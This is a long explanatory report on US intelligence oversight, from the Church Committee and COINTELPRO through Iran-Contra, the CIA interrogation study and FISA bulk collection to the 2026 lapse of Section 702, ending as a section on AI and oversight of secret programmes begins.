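In 1973 senators investigating the Watergate scandal learned that the executive branch had directed intelligence agencies to carry out constitutionally questionable operations at home. On 22 December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had violated its charter by spying on anti-war activists. Five weeks later the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The committee, made up of six Democrats and five Republicans, became known as the Church Committee after its chairman, Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho.

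President Gerald Ford promised to cooperate with the committee. The agencies sometimes sent documents late, but they gave the staff records that no outsider had seen, including the "Family Jewels", the CIA's own account of its misdeeds. The CIA opened its Top Secret files in return for a chance to review a draft report before publication, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records. The committee had up to 150 staff, interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents in 16 months. Even so, some of its inquiries had few staff. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he was 30 and new to foreign intelligence when the committee sent him and one colleague to investigate the NSA.

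The committee held most of its hearings in private and televised a few in the autumn of 1975. Critics accused Church of using the hearings to further a run for president, and he entered the race the following March. Others thought the inquiry was damaging the agencies. Public attention moved away from the abuses after gunmen killed the CIA's station chief in Athens in December 1975.

### What the FBI did to its targets

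The FBI ran COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", from 1956 until the threat of exposure ended it in 1971. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) describes five programmes, aimed at the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, black nationalists and the New Left. FBI officials approved 2,370 actions to disrupt groups or "neutralize" people. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. The official who ran operations against black groups said that, as far as he knew, nobody had died because of a false label. He answered "it just happened that way" when asked whether this was luck or planning.

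The FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King lasted from late 1963 until his death in 1968. After his "I Have a Dream" speech, the FBI's intelligence division decided that he was the most dangerous black leader in the country. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording with a note, which he and his advisers read as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself. The FBI also tried to discredit him with churches, universities, the press and foreign leaders. In 1968 it targeted him partly because its headquarters worried that he might abandon non-violence.

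Some FBI targets were dangerous. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) records that informants helped prevent an ambush of police officers and the bombing of two city blocks. But the FBI's headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. The bureau investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for over 25 years, although its own agents reported in the first year that the group avoided communists. Congress's auditors estimated that only 1.3 per cent of 17,528 domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 led to a prosecution and conviction. The FBI called this figure unfair because it left out investigations of groups.

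### Letters, telegrams and files

The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and built an index of about 1.5 million names from them. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) counts twelve mail-opening programmes, all illegal. CIA officials knew they were breaking the law but worried mainly about the "flap potential", meaning the trouble they would face if anyone found out.

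In August 1967 the CIA also set up a unit to look for foreign influence on American protesters, according to the Rockefeller Commission's *Special Operations Group*. The commission was a separate inquiry that Ford had ordered into the CIA's domestic activities. The unit's work, Operation CHAOS, produced an index of some 300,000 people and files on about 7,200 Americans, although the CIA's charter barred the agency from internal security work.

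The NSA's telegram programme, SHAMROCK, began before the NSA existed. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, army officers asked three telegraph companies in August 1945 for copies of foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime, but the companies agreed on condition that the attorney general protect them from lawsuits. The programme ran until May 1975, and in its later years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month, including Americans' private telegrams. The Church Committee concluded that the programme had violated a 1934 communications law. The companies were among the few outsiders who could have raised the alarm, but they had already secured their legal protection. The NSA never told them that it was reading Americans' messages, and they seem never to have asked.

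Other agencies also gave the NSA lists of people whose international messages they wanted. From 1967 to 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on a list concerned with protest and unrest, which the NSA formalised as Project MINARET in 1969. The lists produced about 2,000 reports but no evidence of significant foreign control over protesters. The NSA marked the reports Top Secret and left its own name off them, partly to protect its methods, but the committee found that the main reason for the unusual secrecy was that the lists included American citizens. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, admitted that the restrictions had made the intelligence much less useful.

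Church saw a larger danger in the NSA's technology than in any of these programmes. On 17 August 1975 he warned on television of its capacity "to make tyranny total in America" (Levin Center, *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, 2021). He wanted to keep the technology, but argued that every agency with such powers should work within the law and under proper supervision.

### The assassination plots

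The Church Committee published *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* on 20 November 1975, over President Ford's objections. The report found that American officials had started plots to kill Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba and Cuba's Fidel Castro. The CIA sent poison to the Congo in 1960, but as far as the committee could tell, Lumumba's Congolese enemies killed him without American help. The plots against Castro lasted from 1960 to 1965 and involved gangsters and poison pills. American officials also encouraged or knew about coup plots that led to the deaths of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile.

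Even with subpoenas and the CIA's own files, the Church Committee could not establish who had authorised the plots against Castro and Lumumba. The reason was plausible denial, a practice in which officials spoke vaguely and kept few records so that a president could deny knowledge of an operation. The committee's *Findings and Conclusions* leaves open whether a president gave an order and officials hid it, or the CIA acted without one. The committee held that the presidents should have known about the plots either way.

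### Who had known

The table shows what the committee and the Rockefeller Commission established about people outside each agency.

| Programme | Presidents in office | Who outside the agency knew or approved |
|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | Eisenhower to Nixon | Some attorneys general, presidential advisers and members of a House subcommittee had notice of two of the five programmes |
| CIA mail opening, 1953–73 | Eisenhower to Nixon | The Postmaster General had a general briefing by January 1954 |
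| CHAOS, 1967–73 | Johnson and Nixon | Presidents had asked for reports on foreign influence |
| SHAMROCK, 1945–75 | Truman to Ford | The defence secretary told the companies in 1947 that Truman and his attorney general approved |
| Protest watch list and MINARET, 1967–73 | Johnson and Nixon | The agencies that supplied the names; senior Justice Department officials learned of it in 1973 |
| Plots against Castro, 1960–65 | Eisenhower to Johnson | Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, heard in May 1962 of a plot the CIA described as over |

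Intelligence agencies could misinform even a president. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI signed a document for Richard Nixon that correctly described mail opening as illegal but falsely said it had stopped. Nixon approved resuming it and withdrew his approval five days later, but the CIA was opening letters the whole time.

Every president from Franklin Roosevelt to Nixon, Democratic or Republican, received or allowed essentially political intelligence. Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who had sent telegrams opposing his defence policy, and Lyndon Johnson asked it to check the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964. Presidents therefore had a personal reason not to supervise the agencies strictly. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said that he could not have stopped it.

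Congress seldom asked how the agencies were spending its money. Complaints from citizens did not help much either. Senator Philip Hart, a member of the committee, admitted that his children had told him for years what the FBI was doing to protesters, and that he had assured them they were wrong. Their warnings were a "fire alarm" in McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, but secrecy made them easy for him to ignore.

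### The machinery that Congress built

The committee made 96 recommendations and warned that exposing past abuses would not be enough to prevent new ones. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court. Congress also considered a detailed legal charter for all the agencies but never passed one.

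Congress had already begun to regulate covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad in which the American role is meant to stay hidden. A law of December 1974 required the president to approve each CIA operation personally and report it to Congress, which made plausible denial much harder. Since amendments in 1980 and 1991, the president's written finding and his advance report to the intelligence committees have had to follow these rules:

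- The president must find that the action supports foreign policy aims and is important to national security.
- The finding cannot approve something that has already happened, or authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute.
- In extraordinary circumstances the president can limit his report to eight people: the two party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each intelligence committee.
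- If he gives no notice beforehand, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

The eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight, usually hear about an operation without their staff. They cannot veto it or discuss it with colleagues who lack access. A senator who suspects that an operation is illegal may have no lawyer to ask, and one who wants to cut off its funding has to persuade colleagues without telling them why. Since 2010 the president has had to give the other committee members a general description of a restricted finding and reconsider the restriction after 180 days.

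Congress also relies on inspectors general, officials inside agencies who investigate waste and wrongdoing and report to both legislators and the agency's head. The CIA's inspector general gained this independence in 1989. The president can dismiss inspectors general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons.

### Iran-Contra

In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and other intelligence agencies from spending money to help the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, raised money from private donors and foreign governments instead. Meanwhile, President Ronald Reagan approved secret missile sales to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. Oliver North, a council staff member, diverted some of the profits to the Contras.

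On 17 January 1986, Reagan broke the system's main rule by signing a finding that ordered the CIA's director not to tell the intelligence committees about the arms sales to Iran. The committees learned of the sales almost ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine published the story. In August 1986, members of the House committee had questioned Oliver North about press reports that he was helping the Contras, but he lied to them and they did not pursue the matter.

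The affair showed how much the oversight committees depended on honest answers. It also showed that Congress's power over spending constrains the executive only while the executive needs Congress's money. Republicans on the investigating committees, led by Dick Cheney, thought that Reagan's staff had made mistakes, but that Congress had also intruded on the president's authority over foreign policy.

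Few people suffered lasting penalties. An independent prosecutor charged 14 people and won 11 convictions. Congress had given North and his superior, John Poindexter, immunity so that they would testify publicly, and appeal courts overturned their convictions because that testimony might have influenced the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in December 1992.

### The Senate's interrogation study

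After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and interrogated some of them using methods that included waterboarding, which simulates drowning. It briefed leaders of the intelligence committees in September 2002, after the harshest interrogations had begun. It did not brief the full committees until 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush announced the programme to the public.

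The Senate Intelligence Committee voted in 2009 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation program. Its staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and in 2012 completed a study of over 6,700 pages. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The committee counted at least 119 detainees, of whom at least 26 did not meet the government's own standard for detention. It concluded that harsh interrogation was not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had given the White House, the Justice Department and Congress inaccurate information about it.

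The CIA accepted that it had managed the programme badly but denied that it had systematically misled anyone. It also maintained that the interrogations had produced useful intelligence. Three former directors, George Tenet, Porter Goss and Michael Hayden, argued that the programme had saved lives. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected the study, and critics objected that its staff had not interviewed the CIA officers involved. The committee answered that a criminal investigation had made interviews difficult and that it had transcripts of earlier ones. The lack of interviews weakens the study's account of motives, but CIA cables and emails are good evidence of what officers did and what they told others.

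In January 2014 CIA staff searched the committee's part of a computer network that the agency had provided for the study. They wanted to know how Senate staff had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of the study's criticisms. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, accused the CIA of violating the separation of powers. CIA director John Brennan at first denied any hacking, but apologised after the agency's inspector general found in July that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. Although the inspector general had done his job, the CIA still decided whether to punish its own employees, and a panel appointed by Brennan recommended against it.

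More than 90% of the study remains classified. In 2015 a new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies, and several agencies did so in 2017. The public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the study, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it is a congressional record, which the act does not cover. The Justice Department had closed its criminal inquiry in 2012 without charging anyone over the programme.

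The study did lead to one firm limit, a 2015 law restricting interrogators across the government to methods listed in an army manual. Congress could therefore authorise and forbid specific practices once it knew about them, but the CIA had stopped using the methods the study had examined years before the law passed.

### Why oversight stays weak

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress is to blame for much of the weakness in its oversight of intelligence. Members need years to learn this technical subject, but the House limits how long most of them can serve on its intelligence committee. The work also wins few votes, because most voters have no contact with intelligence agencies, few interest groups follow the subject, and members cannot advertise successes that are still secret. Members seeking re-election can do more for constituents on a committee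 that handles farming or roads.

Zegart's other point is that the intelligence committees authorise programmes, but the appropriations committees control the funds. An agency that dislikes one committee's demands can appeal to the other.

Loch Johnson, an intelligence scholar who worked for Church during the inquiry, describes a cycle. Most legislators pay little attention to oversight until a scandal or an intelligence failure shocks them. They then investigate intensely, pass some reforms and lose interest again. The Church Committee and the Iran-Contra hearings both fit his account. This cycle helps Congress repair an institution, but it is dangerous when the first shock may be irreversible.

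In 2004 the commission that investigated the 11 September attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional". It proposed either a joint committee modelled on the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy or a single committee in each chamber with power over both policy and funding. Congress reorganised the agencies that year but largely left its own committees alone, because members of the existing committees would have lost influence.

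### What oversight has stopped

Defenders of the system point out that its successes often stay secret, so the public record is mostly failures. Reports describe some operations that legislators stopped or changed. In 1983 the Reagan administration reportedly dropped a plan to overthrow the government of Suriname after the intelligence committees objected. That year the Senate committee also refused to support more money for Nicaragua until the administration rewrote its finding. In 2004 *Time* reported that the White House had scaled back a plan to help favoured candidates in Iraq's election after Nancy Pelosi, then a member of the Gang of Eight, protested. So even a restricted briefing can change a plan if the legislator is senior enough and the president wants to avoid a fight.

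Congress can also refuse publicly, as it did in 1976 when it banned covert aid to armed groups in Angola over the Ford administration's objections. The ban lasted until 1985.

Robert Gates, who directed the CIA from 1991 to 1993, thought fear of questions from Congress restrained officials more than formal refusals did. He wrote in his memoirs that officials might have approved some "awfully crazy schemes" had they not expected Congress to criticize them. Gates had spent years in the meetings he described and had no obvious reason to flatter legislators, who had given him a difficult time over Iran-Contra. Nobody can count the plans officials abandoned for this reason, but the comparison with the 1960s supports him. No public evidence since then has shown an American agency sustaining anything like COINTELPRO for 15 years.

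These successes depended on the president telling someone in time and on officials expecting trouble if he did not. Both became less certain after Trump returned to office.

### Inspectors general and notification since 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. He gave Congress neither the 30 days' notice nor the detailed reasons the law requires. In September Judge Ana Reyes ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. Presidents of both parties have removed inspectors general, and Trump's supporters argue that a president must be able to choose the officials in his own branch. However, an inspector general who can lose the job without warning has less reason to investigate the White House's priorities.

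Disputes also arose repeatedly over which members of Congress should be told about military operations. The senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes, said they had no advance notice of the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, although Republican leaders did. In October, officials briefed a group of Republican senators on strikes against suspected drug boats without inviting Democrats. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the administration told congressional leaders only after the operation had begun, which Trump justified by saying that Congress leaks.

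Leaks are a reasonable concern when soldiers are about to enter a foreign capital. These were also mainly military operations, so late notice did not necessarily break the rules on covert action. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a report within 48 hours of the start of a military operation. But the risk of leaks makes it harder to justify briefing only one party, because a Republican can leak as easily as a Democrat. The Gang of Eight includes both parties so that at least four of its members have a political reason to ask hard questions. Briefing only the president's allies leaves out the members with the most reason to object.

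## What did surveillance after 2001 show about secret courts and secret law?

The intelligence committees are told about programmes, but the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) gave judges the job of approving wiretaps. In October 2001 President George W. Bush bypassed the court that the act had created. By 2006 he had the court's approval to collect records of nearly every telephone call in the country, under a law that hardly anyone outside the government thought allowed this.

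### A court that usually hears one side

The chief justice of the United States alone chooses the FISA Court's eleven judges from the federal district courts. They serve for up to seven years alongside their ordinary work and take turns hearing cases in a secure courtroom in Washington.

Congress designed the FISA court to rule on one target at a time. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the telephone or account in question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Normally only the government appears, as when police apply for a search warrant, because a suspect who heard about the wiretap would change phones. But a defendant in an ordinary case can usually see the application later and challenge it, while people under FISA surveillance almost never can. The government can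 appeal if the court refuses an application, but there is usually no opponent to appeal an approval.

A judge who hears only one side can often decide whether a particular person works for a foreign government, but will find it much harder to decide what a law means for millions of people.

### From presidential order to court order

On 4 October 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the programme later known as Stellar Wind. Under it, the NSA collected the content of some international calls and emails without court orders. It also collected metadata, the records of who had contacted whom and when. It did this through bulk collection, which means gathering records about large numbers of people without suspicion of each one.

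One Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the legal basis for the programme, arguing that the president's power as commander-in-chief permitted it. The White House would not give his analysis even to the NSA's lawyers. It briefed a few congressional leaders and, from January 2002, the FISA Court's presiding judge, but not the court's other judges.

In late 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over the office where Yoo had worked and concluded that parts of the programme had no sound legal basis. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, fell seriously ill in March 2004, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal. On the evening of 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature instead, but he refused. Bush renewed the programme anyway, then gave way when Comey, the director of the FBI and other officials prepared to resign.

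Officials had stopped a president in secret. That was a real check, but it relied on a few people being willing to lose their jobs, and the public did not hear about it until 2007. Their intervention also changed the legal argument for the surveillance more than the surveillance itself. Bush suspended the bulk collection of internet metadata, but in July 2004 the FISA Court let it resume under a law on devices that record the numbers dialled from a telephone.

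*The New York Times* disclosed part of Stellar Wind on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. Bush confirmed that the NSA was intercepting some international communications but did not mention bulk collection. The administration then moved the rest of the programme under the court, telephone records in May 2006 and international content in January 2007. When another judge narrowed the January approval that spring, the administration turned to Congress, which passed a temporary law in August 2007 and Section 702 of FISA in 2008. Congress had now publicly authorised intercepting foreigners' communications, but it still had not openly debated bulk collection.

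### How "relevant" came to cover nearly every call

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks, let the FBI ask the FISA Court for business records and other "tangible things". From 2006 the FBI had to show reasonable grounds to believe that they were relevant to an authorised investigation. Most readers would have expected this to mean a suspect's hotel bills or car rentals. The government used it to obtain nearly all domestic telephone records, with an argument in three steps:

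1. Terrorists use ordinary telephone companies, and the NSA does not know all their numbers in advance.
2. Analysts can find unknown contacts only by tracing calls through a complete set of records, including old ones.
3. The complete set is therefore relevant to terrorism investigations, even though almost every record in it concerns someone innocent.

A FISA judge accepted this on 24 May 2006 in an order that did not explain why. Fourteen judges had approved the programme 34 times by the summer of 2013, but the court did not set out its full reasoning until that August, after a leak.

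The programme had limits. The records contained no names or conversations, and analysts could begin a search only from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to a terrorist group. They used fewer than 300 such numbers in 2012. But from each one, a search could follow the calls out three steps. If each person had 75 new contacts, the first step would reach 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third more than 420,000.

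The court also relied on a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial. That case concerned one robbery suspect and a few days of calls, so it was weak support for keeping a whole country's records for five years.

Critics call this secret law, because citizens could read Section 215 but not the interpretation that gave it its effect.

### What members of Congress knew

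Before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the executive prepared a short classified paper describing the bulk collection, which members could read in a secure room. But in 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass on the letter offering the paper to all members, so dozens of newly elected representatives may have voted without knowing what the law was being used for. The committee did hold briefings, and defenders of the programme say any member who wanted to know could have found out.

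Members of Congress who knew could not tell their constituents. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, could only warn that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" to learn how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly."

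Wyden had sent Clapper the question the day before. Saying yes would have disclosed a classified programme, but Clapper could have declined to answer or corrected the record later. Wyden's office asked him to correct it, but he apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer only after the programme became public. Prosecutors never charged him, and he kept his job until the administration ended in January 2017.

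### What Snowden disclosed

On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a FISA Court order requiring a Verizon company to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls, including local ones. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who had copied a very large number of classified files. Voters learned about the telephone programme from his leak, seven years after the court first approved it.

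The next day's reports described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails and other content from companies such as Google and Microsoft under Section 702. Later stories revealed that the NSA had monitored the German chancellor's phone and tapped links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Most surveillance of that kind falls under a presidential order, so it never came before the FISA Court.

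The government at first credited its surveillance programmes with helping to stop 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a bipartisan five-member body with access to classified files, checked that claim for the telephone records programme. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The board also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The dissenters thought the government's reading was reasonable.

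In *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court in New York agreed with the board's majority on 7 May 2015. It held that if all records were relevant because some might one day be useful, the word "relevant" would set no limit. The government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation by renewing the law, but the judges replied that Congress could not have approved a reading that the public and many legislators did not know about.

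Less than a month later, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. It ended bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the telephone companies. The NSA could then ask the companies for records of calls up to two steps from an approved target. The Act also required the executive to publish significant FISA Court opinions, redacted if necessary. The narrower programme still brought in 534 million call records in 2017, starting from 40 targets. The NSA suspended it in early 2019 after receiving records it had no right to, and Congress let Section 215 expire in March 2020.

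That September, in *United States v. Moalin*, another appeals court held that the bulk collection had been illegal and might well have been unconstitutional. It still upheld Moalin's conviction, because the evidence at his trial did not depend on the collection. The judges added that officials' public claims about the programme's role in the case did not match the classified record.

The judges who approved bulk collection in secret had heard only the government's side. The first appeals court to hear both sides unanimously rejected bulk collection. A New York trial judge had also heard both sides, in 2013, and ruled for the government, so open argument does not guarantee that result. But it gave opponents a chance to test the government's claims and to appeal if they lost.

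### Why earlier lawsuits failed

American courts hear a case only from someone with standing, which normally requires proof of a concrete injury. People under secret surveillance can rarely provide that proof. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners whom the NSA was likely to target. The Supreme Court dismissed their case five to four in February 2013, holding that their fears relied on a "speculative chain of possibilities".

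The government had assured the justices that someone else could bring a challenge, because prosecutors would tell defendants when evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when the surveillance led to evidence indirectly, and they began to do so only in October 2013. By then the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had the standing that Amnesty lacked, because it was a Verizon customer and could point to the leaked order.

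Plaintiffs who can show an injury still face the state-secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it might harm national security. Officials once accidentally sent an Islamic charity a classified document that seemed to show the NSA had listened to its calls. In 2007 an appeals court barred the charity from using the document or its lawyers' memories of it. AT&T customers who sued the NSA in 2008 litigated for 14 years without getting a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

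Some secrets do need the state secrets privilege, since a foreign spy could learn from a trial that the government was watching him. But judges often have to take the executive's word about the danger. The Supreme Court endorsed the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of men who died in a bomber crash. The accident report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and seemed to contain few secrets.

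### Is the FISA Court a rubber stamp?

From 1979 to 2012 the FISA Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 surveillance applications. Ordinary judges rejected a similarly small share of criminal wiretap requests, denying five of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012, according to a letter from the FISA Court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton. Government lawyers also withdraw or rewrite weak applications after the court's staff object. Walton reported that 24.4 per cent of applications changed substantially in this way over three months of 2013. The court's fuller figures for 2017 show that it modified 391 of 1,614 applications and denied 76 in whole or part.

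The court has also severely rebuked the agencies. In 2009 Walton found that the NSA had been checking incoming telephone records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, although only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion. For the next six months, analysts needed the court's permission for almost every search. In 2011 Judge John Bates found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and held that its rules for handling them were unconstitutional. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

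These opinions show that the judges did not approve requests automatically, but also that the court relied heavily on the agencies to report their own mistakes. Walton has said that the court has no means of investigating violations itself. Voters could not read either opinion until after Snowden's leak. The approval rate barely reflects the court's largest mistake, because the May 2006 order was one approved application among thousands but covered nearly everyone in the country.

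To give the judges a view besides the government's, Congress used the 2015 act to create a panel of outside advisers who argue on difficult questions. A 2024 law generally requires the court to hear from one of them in its yearly review of Section 702. According to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), the advisers warned that the government's expanded checks on foreign travellers might expose more information about Americans, and officials responded by restricting what the NSA could pass on.

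The 2024 law also let congressional leaders and senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees attend the court. The Justice Department's rules restrict note-taking and discussion with colleagues, and let officials exclude observers from parts of a hearing. In November 2025 the chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Judiciary Committee complained.

### Searching for Americans in foreign intelligence

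Section 702 gives the FISA Court a different job from its original one. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit the kinds of intelligence they want and their rules for choosing targets, searching the results and protecting Americans. The court reviews these rules but does not approve the targets. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democrats on the House intelligence committee, puts the number of targets at about 350,000 foreigners abroad. Each target must be a particular foreigner, so the board does not count Section 702 as bulk collection.

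If a surveillance target writes to an American, the exchange goes into the database, and the FBI can search for it by the American's name without a warrant. In April 2022 the FISA Court found that the FBI had broken the rules on a large scale. Locke Step puts the number of improper searches at more than 278,000 in the newsletter article *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*. The searches covered people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

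Reformers want a judge to approve searches for Americans in messages collected under Section 702. Intelligence officials reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that waiting for a warrant could delay the discovery of a plot. In 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a 212–212 vote. Congress instead renewed Section 702 for two years and required FBI staff to get approval and record a justification before searching for an American. The Justice Department must audit every such search.

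These searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and the board's staff found that 98.5 per cent of those made in the law's first months followed the rules. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, takes this as strong evidence that the reforms work. The improvement is probably real, since the Justice Department's inspector general also thought that the widespread misuse had ended. But Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) points out that the 2025 figure was up from 5,518 in 2024. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 to 839.

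The totals also omit some searches. From 2014 the FBI's system had a menu that let analysts pick a person who had been in contact with a target and read that person's messages. The software did not record this as a search or ask for a justification. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that each use was a search, and the FBI rebuilt the tool. PCLOB considers the privacy risk minimal because the messages had nearly always appeared in an earlier search. The risk may be minimal, but the rules are meant to stop officials from singling out an American without a reason, and nobody can now count how often the menu was used that way.

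The court considered such filters again in March 2026. According to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a WIRED report, it objected that they let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals and records, but approved another year of surveillance. Senators Wyden and Adam Schiff say the administration missed its own 13 September deadline for releasing the ruling. The ruling was still secret in late November, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the law.

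### The law expires and collection continues

An expiry date should be one of the legislature's best controls, because officials lose the power unless members vote to renew it. Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and President Trump wanted to extend it unchanged for 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block that plan. Congress passed a short extension instead. The House then approved three more years without a warrant requirement, but the Senate would not accept the ban on a government digital currency that the House had attached. A second extension lasted until June.

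On 5 June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House's bill. Six days later the House rejected a three-week extension. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted no, which Locke Step attributes to the lack of a warrant requirement.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but the surveillance did not stop. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2008 transition rule keeps existing orders in force until they expire, and the FISA Court had approved a year's collection in March. Congress wrote that rule, so the continued surveillance has a legal basis, but the rule also means that refusing to renew the law takes months to have any effect. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen had urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to authorise surveillance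 in the law's place. Such an order would have brought back the arrangement of 2001, this time at legislators' suggestion.

Democrats won both chambers in November. Jim Himes, their senior member on the House intelligence committee, urged colleagues to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met, because the new Congress's version would be "very different". Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that supporters want to attach the renewal to a larger bill, and fear that companies will refuse to cooperate once the court's orders expire on 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that Section 702's lapse had not substantially reduced collection so far. Congress therefore had time to hold a separate vote on warrants. As of 18 November, legislators had not decided whether to put the renewal in the annual defence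 bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### A watchdog with one member

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) showed that outsiders with security clearances could check a secret programme and tell the public what it had achieved. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, and the board needs three members for a quorum.

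Staff therefore wrote the board's 2026 report on Section 702 without a vote by a full board. The report warned that the FBI might now be searching for Americans too little. Wyden and civil liberties groups dismissed it as the opinion of one Trump appointee. The board replied that its staff had followed rules adopted by the full board in 2024, and the full board had also approved the project. The report's figures are useful, and several come from other official reviews. But the board had no other member who could disagree, whereas readers in 2014 could compare the majority's legal reasoning with two written dissents.

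A federal district court ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered the members reinstated, but the government appealed (Cato Institute, 2026). *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that two of the Democrats were still fighting the case in November. Their lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the president's executive office.

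### Artificial intelligence and the database

By early December no agency seems to have said publicly whether it uses frontier models on data collected under Section 702. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, a coalition warns in general terms that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale, but gives no example of official use. The warning is reasonable given Trump's June memorandum on wider use of advanced models in national security agencies. Section 702's safeguards apply when someone searches for an American, and the government took more than a decade to decide that choosing a name from a menu counted as a search. Voters do not know whether the government would also count it as a search if a model read thousands of messages and produced the names itself.

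## Does AI make secret programmes harder to oversee?

When the FISA Court rebuked the NSA in 2009 over its telephone records programme, officials could explain what their software had done wrong. With an AI model, they might not be able to. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, wrote *The Double Black Box* (2025) about this problem.

### One black box inside another

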